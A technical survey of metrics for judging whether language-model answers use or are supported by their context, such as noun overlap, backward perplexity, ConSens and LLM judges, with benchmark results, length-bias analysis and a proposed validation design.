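BEGIN's labels record whether the document supports a reply, which can be very different from whether the model used the document. In one of the benchmark's examples, the document says that Ringo Starr and George Carlin narrated *Thomas the Tank Engine*, and separately gives the number of Pokémon episodes. The model replied that Pokémon was created by Ringo Starr and directed by George Carlin. The reply is labelled "not attributable", but it is hard to see where else the two names came from. A good measure of context use should give this reply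 a high score, which would count as an error against BEGIN's labels. Conversely, a model could recite a fact from training that the document happens to confirm, and the reply would be labelled "fully attributable".

The AUC of 0.907 is therefore good evidence that PMI-FAITH can detect support in short replies from small, older chatbots, but only indirect evidence about context use.

### The three ConSens experiments

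Vankov and colleagues came closer to testing context use because they controlled which text the generator or the scorer had. They compared ConSens with two other scores. The first used GPT-4 Turbo as a judge to list the main points of an answer and check what share of them the context supported. The second measured the similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the context.

| Experiment | ConSens | Language-model judge | Embedding similarity |
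|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers written with or without the source | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 2. Two key sentences removed | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 3. One of three documents removed | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 |

All the figures are AUCs. Vankov and colleagues did not include a word-overlap score, so the table says nothing directly about noun overlap.

The first experiment used WikiEval, a set of questions that Es and colleagues built from 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022. ChatGPT had answered each question twice, once with the relevant page and once from memory. ConSens averaged 0.83 for the answers written with the page and −0.34 for those written from memory. This tests the first check directly, because we know which answers could have used the source.

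It is also an easy test. The version of ChatGPT that wrote the answers had probably learned little about such recent events, so many of its answers from memory were likely to be wrong or vague. Their average score of −0.34 is consistent with this, because it means the page usually made those answers less probable. The judge, which checks only whether the page supports an answer, did exactly as well as ConSens, so the experiment can't show whether ConSens detects context use or just support. Testing that would require correct answers that the generator wrote from memory. With only 50 answers in each group, an AUC of 0.92 has a margin of error of about ±0.06.

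In the second experiment, GPT-4o wrote a question about two consecutive sentences in a biomedical abstract, then answered it with the whole abstract as context. Vankov and colleagues scored each of the 657 answers twice, once with the full abstract and once without those two sentences. The answer was the same both times, so its length and format could not affect the comparison. Removing the two sentences also barely changed the topic of the context.

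When the key sentences were removed from the abstract, the average ConSens score fell from 0.95 to 0.27. A valid score should fall in this case, but 0.27 is still well above zero, and some answers still scored close to 1. The rest of the abstract evidently makes the answer's vocabulary more predictable, much as answers in the ELI5 experiment shared nouns with paragraphs the generator had never seen. A single positive ConSens score is therefore weak evidence that the answer depended on any particular passage.

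The third experiment added two more abstracts to the context. Removing the abstract the question was based on produced the lowest of the three scores 89.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. This result covers only the 88.2% of questions for which the retriever found the right abstract. The other two abstracts were probably less relevant to the question, so the test doesn't show how well ConSens performs when documents repeat each other.

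In the second and third experiments, GPT-4o did not regenerate its answers after the text was removed, so a lower score shows only that the scorer, a small Llama model, relied on the passage. Rerunning GPT-4o with the shortened abstracts would have identified which of its answers depended on the two sentences.

### When the benchmark or the judge is at fault

A metric can look valid because the test is too easy. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested a detector that combines embedding similarity, a classifier for whether the source implies the answer, and the similarity of individual words. Sinha set its threshold to catch 95% of hallucinated answers, then counted how many faithful answers it wrongly flagged:

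| Test set | Source of the hallucinations | Faithful answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 biographies | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Six language models | 88% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 100% |

On HaluEval, the embedding detector caught 94.5% of the hallucinations but also flagged every faithful answer. Flagging everything would have caught all the hallucinations with the same number of false alarms. The WikiBio figure is less reliable because only about 8% of that set, roughly 20 texts, is free of errors. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge on HaluEval, caught 67% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 7% of faithful answers. When Sinha relaxed the embedding detector to catch about the same share of hallucinations, it still flagged some 78% of faithful answers.

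Swapped answers are easy to detect because they are off-topic as well as wrong. Noun overlap and backward perplexity would probably also do very well on them, but the result would be equally uninformative. An answer about jellyfish shares few nouns with a passage about the Halden bridge and hardly helps to predict a question about the bridge.

Labels can also record a different property from the one the evaluator wants to measure. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had a person label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions as factually correct or hallucinated. A second person labelled 300 of them, and the two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Seven language models then labelled the same answers with two prompts. Under one prompt, information missing from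 the short reference answer counted as a hallucination, while under the other only contradictions and false claims did.

GPT-5.4's agreement with the human labels was between 0.02 and 0.31 with the first prompt and between 0.62 and 0.78 with the second, depending on which model had written the answers. Claude Opus 4.7's agreement changed much less, from 0.69–0.74 to 0.71–0.76. On one model's answers, GPT-5.4 with the first prompt flagged every answer the person had rejected, but also 144 that the person had accepted. Many such answers were correct but added true details that the reference didn't contain. In a follow-up test, removing the extra details lowered the share of correct answers that were flagged from 52.9% to 23.2%.

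GPT-5.4 may have applied the first prompt correctly. Valjakka and colleagues note that its labels are errors only if the aim is to measure factual correctness. Still, a metric could look poor on one version of the benchmark and good on the other, even though both versions use the same answers and the same word, "hallucination". Neither version would show whether the metric measures context use, because the answers were written without any context.

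Language-model judges have other weaknesses when the answers are based on a context. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, built ContextualJudgeBench from 2,000 pairs of responses. One response in each pair is better because it answers or declines appropriately, is more faithful to the context, covers more of the essential information, or is more concise. A judge sees each pair in both orders and has to choose the better response both times, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

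The best judge, OpenAI's o1, succeeded on 55.3% of pairs, but its success rate varied widely by criterion and task. When the pairs differed in faithfulness, o1 scored 84.4% on question answering and 59.2% on summaries. When they differed in conciseness, it scored only 15.3% on question answering, which is below chance and probably reflects a preference for longer responses. The judges are old by now, and current models would probably do better.

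Judges sometimes reached the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the explanations of six judges for whether each had applied the intended criterion. Counting a verdict as correct only if it had lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. GPT-4o can also make mistakes, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But the drop was small for faithfulness and large for completeness and conciseness, which suggests that judges are more reliable at assessing whether the context supports an answer than at assessing the answer's overall quality.

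An answer's format can affect even a simple accuracy score. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six models lists of facts from a database and compared two prompts. The strict prompt told them to use only the supplied facts and to begin with "Answer:". The permissive prompt let them add their own knowledge and did not specify a format. A program extracted each answer by looking for the "Answer:" line, and if there was none, it tried to find the answer in the free text.

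The strict prompt seemed to lower the models' F1 by 0.045 with that fallback switched on, but to raise it by 0.039 when the same responses were scored with the fallback off. Both differences were statistically significant. The fallback had rescued 76 responses, all written with the permissive prompt. Canedo concluded that neither number measures the effect of the instruction, and that collecting more responses would not have helped.

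Canedo also retracted an earlier finding that supplying facts made answers worse on questions that need three or four steps of reasoning. Only the runs with facts had used the strict prompt. When both sets of runs used it, the apparent loss of 0.338 on four-step questions became a gain of 0.147, though with only 12 such questions the gain could be due to chance. A similar difference in prompts can distort any test that compares answers written with and without context.

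### The record of noun overlap and backward perplexity

Neither score seems to have faced all four checks:

| Check | Noun-overlap score | Backward perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Separates known context use from known non-use | Inconclusive: a gap of 2.7 points in the ELI5 experiment | Apparently untested |
| Falls when the key passage is missing | Cannot rise, but apparently untested against removing an irrelevant passage | Fails if the answer stays the same |
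| Agrees with human labels | Only similar word counts tested, and only for support | Apparently untested |
| Does not track something else | Fails on topic | Likely to fail when answers repeat the question |

The small gap in the ELI5 experiment could mean that the score is insensitive or that the answers made little use of their context. Knowledge F1, a similar word-overlap score, rose sharply when Shuster and colleagues gave their model the right Wizard of Wikipedia passage, so word overlap can respond strongly when a model relies on its source.

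Noun overlap passes part of the second check automatically. Deleting text from the context can remove matches but never add any, so the score cannot rise. A real test would compare the drop in score after deleting a relevant passage with the drop after deleting an irrelevant one of equal length.

The closest evidence for the third check is the AUC of 0.804 for word overlap on BEGIN, along with the tests of K-Precision. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, people judged 544 answers, and GPT-4's ratings matched their judgements more closely than any other metric, including K-Precision. Both sets of labels record whether the context supports the answer.

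Backward perplexity cannot pass the second check unless a new answer is generated, because its formula does not include the context. It has only indirect support as a measure of relevance, from the question-generating score in Ragas and the answer-choosing experiment by Yerram and colleagues. No published study seems to have tested backward perplexity itself against human judgements of relevance.

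### A small validation for both scores

An evaluator could fill most of these gaps with a few hundred answers:

1. Write 100 passages about invented subjects, each in two versions that differ only in details such as names and dates. Write two questions about each passage.
2. Have the generator answer the first question with each version, using the same instruction and answer format. Keep the answers that follow the details of the version supplied. These answers are known to use their context.
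3. Compute both scores for each answer, first with the version it came from and then with the other version.
4. Find 100 real questions that the generator answers correctly with no context, and score those answers against real passages that confirm them. These answers are supported, but the generator never saw the passages.
5. Have the generator answer the second question about each invented passage too. Compute the perplexity of the first question given its own answer, then given the answer to the second question.
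6. Ask two people to label a sample of the answers for support and relevance.

Step 3 holds length, topic and format constant. Suppose the second version of the bridge passage is "The Halden bridge was built in 1937 by the engineer Daniel Marsh from local sandstone." Answer A has a noun-overlap score of 4/6 with the original passage and 0/6 with this one. Its backward perplexity is 4.5 with either passage, so the AUC for that score must be 0.5.

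Noun overlap should do well in step 3, because invented details rarely match by accident. Step 4 is much harder, because an answer that correctly names the capital of Germany from memory will match a passage about Berlin, and noun overlap may score it as high as an answer copied from the passage. The AUC between the answers from step 2 and those from step 4 would show how well a high score indicates context use when the source supports both groups. Real and invented subjects might also produce answers of different lengths, so the evaluator should calculate the AUC for length alone. The evaluator could also use the same answers to test a forward contrast with little extra work.

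Step 5 gives backward perplexity a fair test of relevance. Both answers are about the same bridge, so an answer can't score well just by naming it. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) found that perplexity tends to be higher for short texts, so the question being scored has to stay the same. Adding a few non-answers that only restate the question would show how easily repetition alone can improve the score.

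For step 6, the labellers should judge only from the text in front of them. The two annotators for *ragR* followed this rule and could not consult outside sources or each other. The sample also needs enough bad answers. In the K-Precision study, only 5.7% of answers had no support, so 200 ordinary answers would include about 11. An evaluator can add more bad answers by changing dates or reversing claims in good ones. Santillana validated a claim-checking metric on 207 texts that included controlled alterations like these.

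A few dozen labels would not be enough. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) puts the standard error of a correlation from 50 examples at about 0.14, and says this is too small a sample to validate a ranking of its 122 system configurations. With 200 labelled answers, the standard error would be about 0.07. An AUC of 0.8 from 100 answers in each group would have a margin of error of about 0.06. Answers about the same passage are not independent, so the evaluator should calculate these margins by resampling whole passages.

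## Long and open-ended answers

Most of the example answers so far are one or two sentences long and respond to questions with a single right answer. Language models often write several paragraphs in reply to questions with many good answers, and all of these scores are harder to interpret for those replies.

### How length distorts each score

Suppose answer A has 20 tokens. Ten of them come from the context and gain 4 nats each, meaning the context raises the natural log-probability of each by 4. The other ten gain nothing. In a longer version, the generator adds 180 tokens of general remarks about bridges from memory. These tokens also gain nothing, and they include 44 nouns that don't occur in the context.

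| Score | 20 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Forward contrast, sum | 40 | 40 |
| Forward contrast, average per token | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Perplexity without context divided by perplexity with it | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| ConSens with standard perplexity | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Noun-overlap score | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/50 = 0.08 |
| Backward perplexity | 4.5 | about 4.5 |

The generator took the same facts from the context both times, but every average makes the longer answer look almost independent of the context. Shomee and colleagues average over tokens to avoid length bias, but this still happens. Given this dilution, their 1–2% drops in confidence look less negligible. In a 200-token answer, a 1.5% drop adds up to about 3 nats, close to what the word "Ruth" gained in the earlier example.

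Adding up the gains avoids the dilution only if the other tokens gain nothing. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text* (2024) doubled the preceding text available to long-context models, and in almost all settings more than 40% of tokens became more predictable. If each of the 180 extra tokens gained just 0.1 nats because the context is also about a bridge, the sum would rise from 40 to 58 nats, and the longer answer would seem to use its context more.

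A long answer also makes its own later words easier to predict. When the scorer computes the answer's probability without the source, it still reads the answer's earlier sentences. If the first sentence names Ruth Okoro, the name is fairly predictable in the fifth, so the source raises its probability little there. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that tokens near the end of a response have higher log-probabilities than those near the beginning. The source therefore tends to have less room to raise the probability of later tokens.

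A long context raises the noun-overlap score by creating more chance matches, which is the opposite of a long answer's effect. In the ELI5 experiment, seven random paragraphs contained 11.9% of an answer's nouns, names and numbers. If each paragraph matched words independently, 70 random paragraphs would contain about 72% of them (1 − 0.881¹⁰). The real figure would be lower, because common nouns such as "people" match early and some rare names never match. Even so, a noun-overlap score of 0.7 is much weaker evidence that an answer used its context when that context is a whole report than when it is one paragraph.

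Backward perplexity hardly changes with answer length, but only because the first sentence of a long answer already makes the question predictable. The rest could be false or about a different subject without affecting the score much. Long answers also often open by restating the question, which lowers backward perplexity without adding information.

### When many answers are good

Two good explanations of how stone bridges stay up would share few nouns beyond "stone" and "bridge" if one described the forces in an arch and the other described foundations and mortar.

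Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Reading Between the Chapters*, measured this variation. Their 1,853 questions about 14 books of fiction each require evidence from two or more distant parts of a book. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.7 Sol each wrote a reference answer to every question, and a third model graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. Both sets averaged 91.4 out of 100. Yet the average ROUGE-1 (single-word overlap) between the two references was only 0.28, and the overlap in two-word sequences was 0.06.

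The first version of their question-answering system had a ROUGE-1 of 0.26 with the references, almost as high as the two references had with each other, although a judge model found 17% of its answers completely different from the references. Comparing embeddings didn't help, since the system's answers had an average similarity of 0.62 to the references, while the references had a similarity of only 0.54 to each other. These averages mix right and wrong answers, so they are only indirect evidence that such scores can't tell them apart. They also measure similarity to another answer, not to the context. But they show that competent writers word their answers very differently even when they have the same evidence.

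A good answer may also need knowledge from outside the context. If a user supplies a bridge inspection report and asks whether the cracks are dangerous, a helpful answer takes the size of the cracks from the report and explains from general knowledge what size is worrying. That explanation lowers the noun-overlap score, the average contrast and the share of supported statements.

People who write from sources do this too. *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* includes answers that people wrote using documents they had found. An automatic classifier judged that the documents supported 76% of the sentences in these answers, compared with 91% for WebGPT, a model trained to answer from search results. The classifier seems rather strict, since it accepted 74% of GPT-3.5's sentences while human annotators accepted 85%. Still, 100% support is the wrong target for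 many open questions, though it may be the right one for a summary of a contract.

Broad questions cause a different problem for backward perplexity. Almost any paragraph about stone bridges makes "How do stone bridges stay up?" easy to predict, even a paragraph about their history that never mentions an arch. Shomee and colleagues address the same weakness in the question-generating score from Ragas. Their method replaces terms such as "electrical grid" with a general placeholder before a language model writes questions from the answer, so that naming the topic raises the score less. If this hides too much, an answer about the wrong kind of infrastructure could score as well as one about the right kind.

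### What human ratings of long answers show

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and economics, to compare pairs of answers to questions from Reddit and explain their choices. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. The researchers then tested 12 automatic metrics against these judgements and those from two earlier studies. No metric reliably predicted which answer people preferred.

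One metric was the probability of the question given the answer, computed with a model called T0. The two answers in a pair share a question, so this ranks them exactly as backward perplexity would. Backward perplexity has therefore faced human judgement at least once under another name, although people were judging overall quality, not relevance. The table shows how often each method chose the answer that people preferred:

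| Method | Expert judgements (129 pairs) | WebGPT answers (1,923 pairs) | ELI5 system's answers (370 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the question given the answer | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Choosing the longer answer | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| ROUGE | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Agreement between people | 0.80 | 0.73 | – |

On the expert pairs, the question's probability did better than guessing but no better than choosing the longer answer. The gap of 0.05 could be due to chance, given so few pairs. On the much larger WebGPT set, the question's probability did barely better than guessing.

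The experts often explained that they chose an answer because it was accurate or complete, which suggests why a single score does badly. One expert preferred an answer about baldness that covered both hormones and the environment over an answer that gave only one theory. Neither backward perplexity nor a measure of context use can detect that an answer leaves out a cause.

*Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, also from 2023, tested how documents affect the predictability of answers. GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, a small open model, answered 271 ELI5 questions with different contexts, and GPT-2-XL computed the perplexity of each answer:

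| Context | GPT-3.5, words | GPT-3.5, perplexity | Alpaca, words | Alpaca, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 219 | 6.13 | 113 | 11.95 |
| Random documents | 183 | 6.76 | 121 | 11.92 |
| Relevant documents, chosen by WebGPT | 185 | 11.63 | 145 | 13.27 |

Relevant documents probably made the answers less predictable because GPT-2-XL scored each answer without the documents in its input. A generator that uses its documents copies rare names and terms from them, and a scoring model without those documents assigns these words low probability. Length doesn't explain the rise for GPT-3.5, because random documents shortened its answers just as much but barely changed their perplexity. The effect was much smaller for Alpaca, and documents from an ordinary Bing search lowered the perplexity of its answers to 10.81.

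This experiment measured only the no-context half of the forward contrast. High perplexity without context is consistent with an answer that drew on its documents, but also with one full of invented names. Telling these cases apart requires scoring the answer with the documents as well. An evaluator who treats low perplexity on this measure as a sign of quality would penalise the generator for using its context.

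The same experiment suggests that a relevance score can fall because an answer uses its context. RankGen, a model that rates how well a text continues from the question, gave GPT-3.5's answers an average of 12.77 without documents and 11.97 with the relevant ones. The researchers suggest that new information from the documents made the answers less predictable from the question alone.

#### What changed after 2023

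Language-model judges are now an exception to the finding that no automatic metric works. Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, collected 5,236 answers from seven models and had people rate 2,079 of them for correctness and informativeness. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.55 with detailed scoring instructions and 0.42 without them. The correlation was 0.11 for ROUGE-L and 0.12 for the answer-relevance score from Ragas.

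On ANTIQUE, a set of open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, the reported average correlations were 0.85 for the judge with detailed instructions and 0.28 for answer relevance. Averaging the seven models' separate correlations gives lower values, 0.71 for the judge and 0.14 for answer relevance. Differences between strong and weak models may explain some of the reported agreement. The test was also somewhat unfair to answer relevance, since nobody rated relevance itself.

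ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.56 on WikiEval, where the questions are factual and have definite answers, but −0.08 on ANTIQUE. Both datasets have long answers, so how well word overlap works seems to depend more on how open-ended the question is than on how long the answer is.

Xian and colleagues report a length bias in language-model judges in their results and conclusion, although their introduction says there is no significant one. Claude 3.5's scores rose with length on two of the datasets, and GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 seldom gave long answers low scores, a pattern absent from the human ratings. With detailed instructions, GPT-4o also tended to favour answers with rarer words. All three judges agreed less with people on questions that call for evidence or personal experience. These models are now old, but evaluators should test newer judges for the same biases before relying on them.

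### Scoring each sentence

The simplest remedy for dilution is to average the forward contrast over each sentence instead of the whole answer. In the 200-token example, the first sentence would keep its average of 2 nats and the other sentences would average 0. This adds almost no computation because the scorer has already computed the token probabilities.

Bouke compared the two approaches on three benchmarks. The first two columns give the contrast's AUC for ranking individual sentences as supported or unsupported, and the last two give its AUC for detecting answers that contain any unsupported sentence.

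| Benchmark | Sentences, by their own contrast | Sentences, by the whole answer's contrast | Answers, by their lowest sentence | Answers, by their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.745 | 0.690 | 0.814 | 0.736 |
| TofuEval | 0.700 | 0.668 | 0.697 | 0.608 |
| RAGBench | 0.603 | 0.535 | 0.643 | 0.604 |

Sentence scores helped on every benchmark, though the last row's gain for whole answers could be due to chance. The method needs little computation but is not especially accurate. On RAGTruth, a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer used about one forty-seventh of the computation of a 14-billion-parameter judge, but its AUC was 0.717, compared with 0.853 for the judge.

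Bouke notes that an unsupported sentence on the same topic as the context can still gain probability from it. Conversely, a closing sentence that repeats an earlier one is likely to have low contrast even if the context fully supports it, because the scorer can already predict it from the rest of the answer.

Judging an answer by its lowest-scoring sentence creates a new length bias. If each supported sentence has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a fully supported answer of five sentences has a 23% chance of at least one. With 20 sentences, the chance is 64%.

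Whether the lowest sentence score or the average seems better depends partly on the labels. In Bouke's test, an answer counted as unsupported if annotators had marked any part of it, which favours the lowest score. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) found that the average did better when each summary had only one overall label. Five language models judged the summaries sentence by sentence. The average judgement across a summary's sentences matched its label better than the lowest did for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

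They conclude that annotators tend to accept a summary when most of it is right. In summaries labelled faithful, an annotator rechecked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged and found that 61 were unsupported. One of the two clearest benchmarks, HaluEval, is weak evidence about annotators, because ChatGPT wrote its false summaries and the faithful ones appear to be the original reference summaries. The rechecked sentences are more convincing, and they mean that a metric can agree well with overall labels because it misses the same isolated errors that people do.

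### Splitting the answer into claims

A sentence can contain several claims, and some sentences, such as Rashkin and colleagues' example "he was 25 years old", can't be understood on their own. Many evaluators, including Ragas, therefore have a language model rewrite the answer as short, self-contained claims.

Rewriting a response as separate claims can be very accurate. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its researchers checked 410 claims from 15 responses. They found that 409 were faithful to the response, 397 made sense alone, and only three claims were missing. The sample is small, and the researchers were checking their own method.

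*DecMetrics* (2025) notes that even accurate splitters can produce different scores because they divide the same text into different numbers of claims. Answer B scored 0.25 earlier, with one of its four claims supported. Listing "the Halden bridge was built" as a fifth claim, also supported, would raise the score to 2/5, or 0.40. Comparing two systems fairly requires using the same splitter and instructions for both.

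Splitting claims too little also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when a claim with several parts stayed whole, the checker sometimes accepted it on evidence for only one part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved fact-checking when each smaller claim had its own matching evidence and a reliable verdict. With coarser evidence or unreliable verdicts, splitting sometimes made no difference to fact-checking or made it worse.

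Claims are therefore useful for measuring support, though splitting the answer takes one model call and checking the claims usually takes more. They are less suited to measuring context use, because the forward contrast is computed on the tokens that the generator wrote, and the splitter rewords them. To measure context use claim by claim, an evaluator has to trace each claim back to the original words in the answer.

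### Weighting words and matching lengths

Another way to reduce dilution is to leave out words that the context is unlikely to affect. Vankov and colleagues drop function words and question words from ConSens. If 80 of the 200 tokens remain, including the ten from the context, the average gain rises from 0.2 to 0.5 nats and the perplexity ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.6, which is still far below 7.4. The filter can also remove a word that matters. It drops determiners, including "no", so "no granite" becomes "granite".

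A more selective approach is to score only the tokens that gain from the context. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) does this with LongPPL, a measure of how well models handle long texts. LongPPL is a model's perplexity on the tokens that a separate reference model predicts much better with long context. The estimates were often unstable for texts with fewer than ten such tokens, so the researchers skipped those texts.

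Many short answers would fail that test. Using the method to measure context use would also be circular if the same model selected and scored the tokens. In the bridge example, the ten selected tokens would have an average gain of 4 nats in both versions, but ten tokens selected from an answer that ignored its source could gain as much by chance. The number of selected tokens would be more informative if the evaluator compared it with the number for an unrelated context.

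Matching lengths addresses a different problem. Changing the context often changes how much the generator writes, and length itself can affect accuracy. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that the share of correct facts in generated biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. If answers with context are short and answers without it are long, a difference in accuracy could therefore come from length rather than context.

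Using random documents as the control sometimes produces answers of similar length without further adjustment. GPT-3.5 averaged 185 words with relevant documents, 183 with random ones and 219 with none. Alpaca averaged 145, 121 and 113, so the evaluator would need another way to control for length. Asking for a fixed length is easy but may make the generator pad its answer or omit something. Comparing only answers of similar length avoids this, but it discards data and may leave an unrepresentative set of questions.

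An evaluator can also measure a metric's length bias directly. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) does this for judges that compare two answers:

length bias = accuracy when the longer answer is better − accuracy when the shorter answer is better

A judge that always chooses the longer answer scores 1, and a judge unaffected by length scores about 0. Computing this score requires no new answers, but it does require reliable labels for which answer is better.

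### Reporting separate scores

Xu, Song and colleagues recommended replacing a single overall score with separate scores for properties such as accuracy and completeness. For example, an overall average would have hidden a difference that Shomee and colleagues found between two models. GPT-4o's answers contained more specific details that the sources supported, while Gemini 2.5's scored higher on relevance.

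Each score still needs its own validation, but human ratings of long answers are an unreliable standard. Shomee and colleagues had two people rate the same 50 answers, and their ratings correlated at only 0.22 for relevance and 0.35 for context use. The automatic scores correlated slightly better with the human ratings, at about 0.33 and 0.43, but with so few answers the differences could be due to chance. The raters also couldn't see how the generator produced an answer, so their ratings of context use probably reflect whether the source supported or resembled the answer.

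For a long answer, the most informative report gives the scores sentence by sentence. The contrasts below are what one would expect for a longer answer about the Halden bridge:

| Sentence | Forward contrast | Supported by the context | Answers the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Halden bridge was built in 1911 by Ruth Okoro. | High | Yes | Yes |
| She used local granite. | High | Yes | No |
| Granite is a hard, durable stone. | Near zero | No | No |
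| The bridge carried trains until 1954. | Near zero | No | No |

The third sentence adds true background knowledge and the fourth is made up, but they have the same scores. The evaluator has to check the facts against another source to tell them apart.
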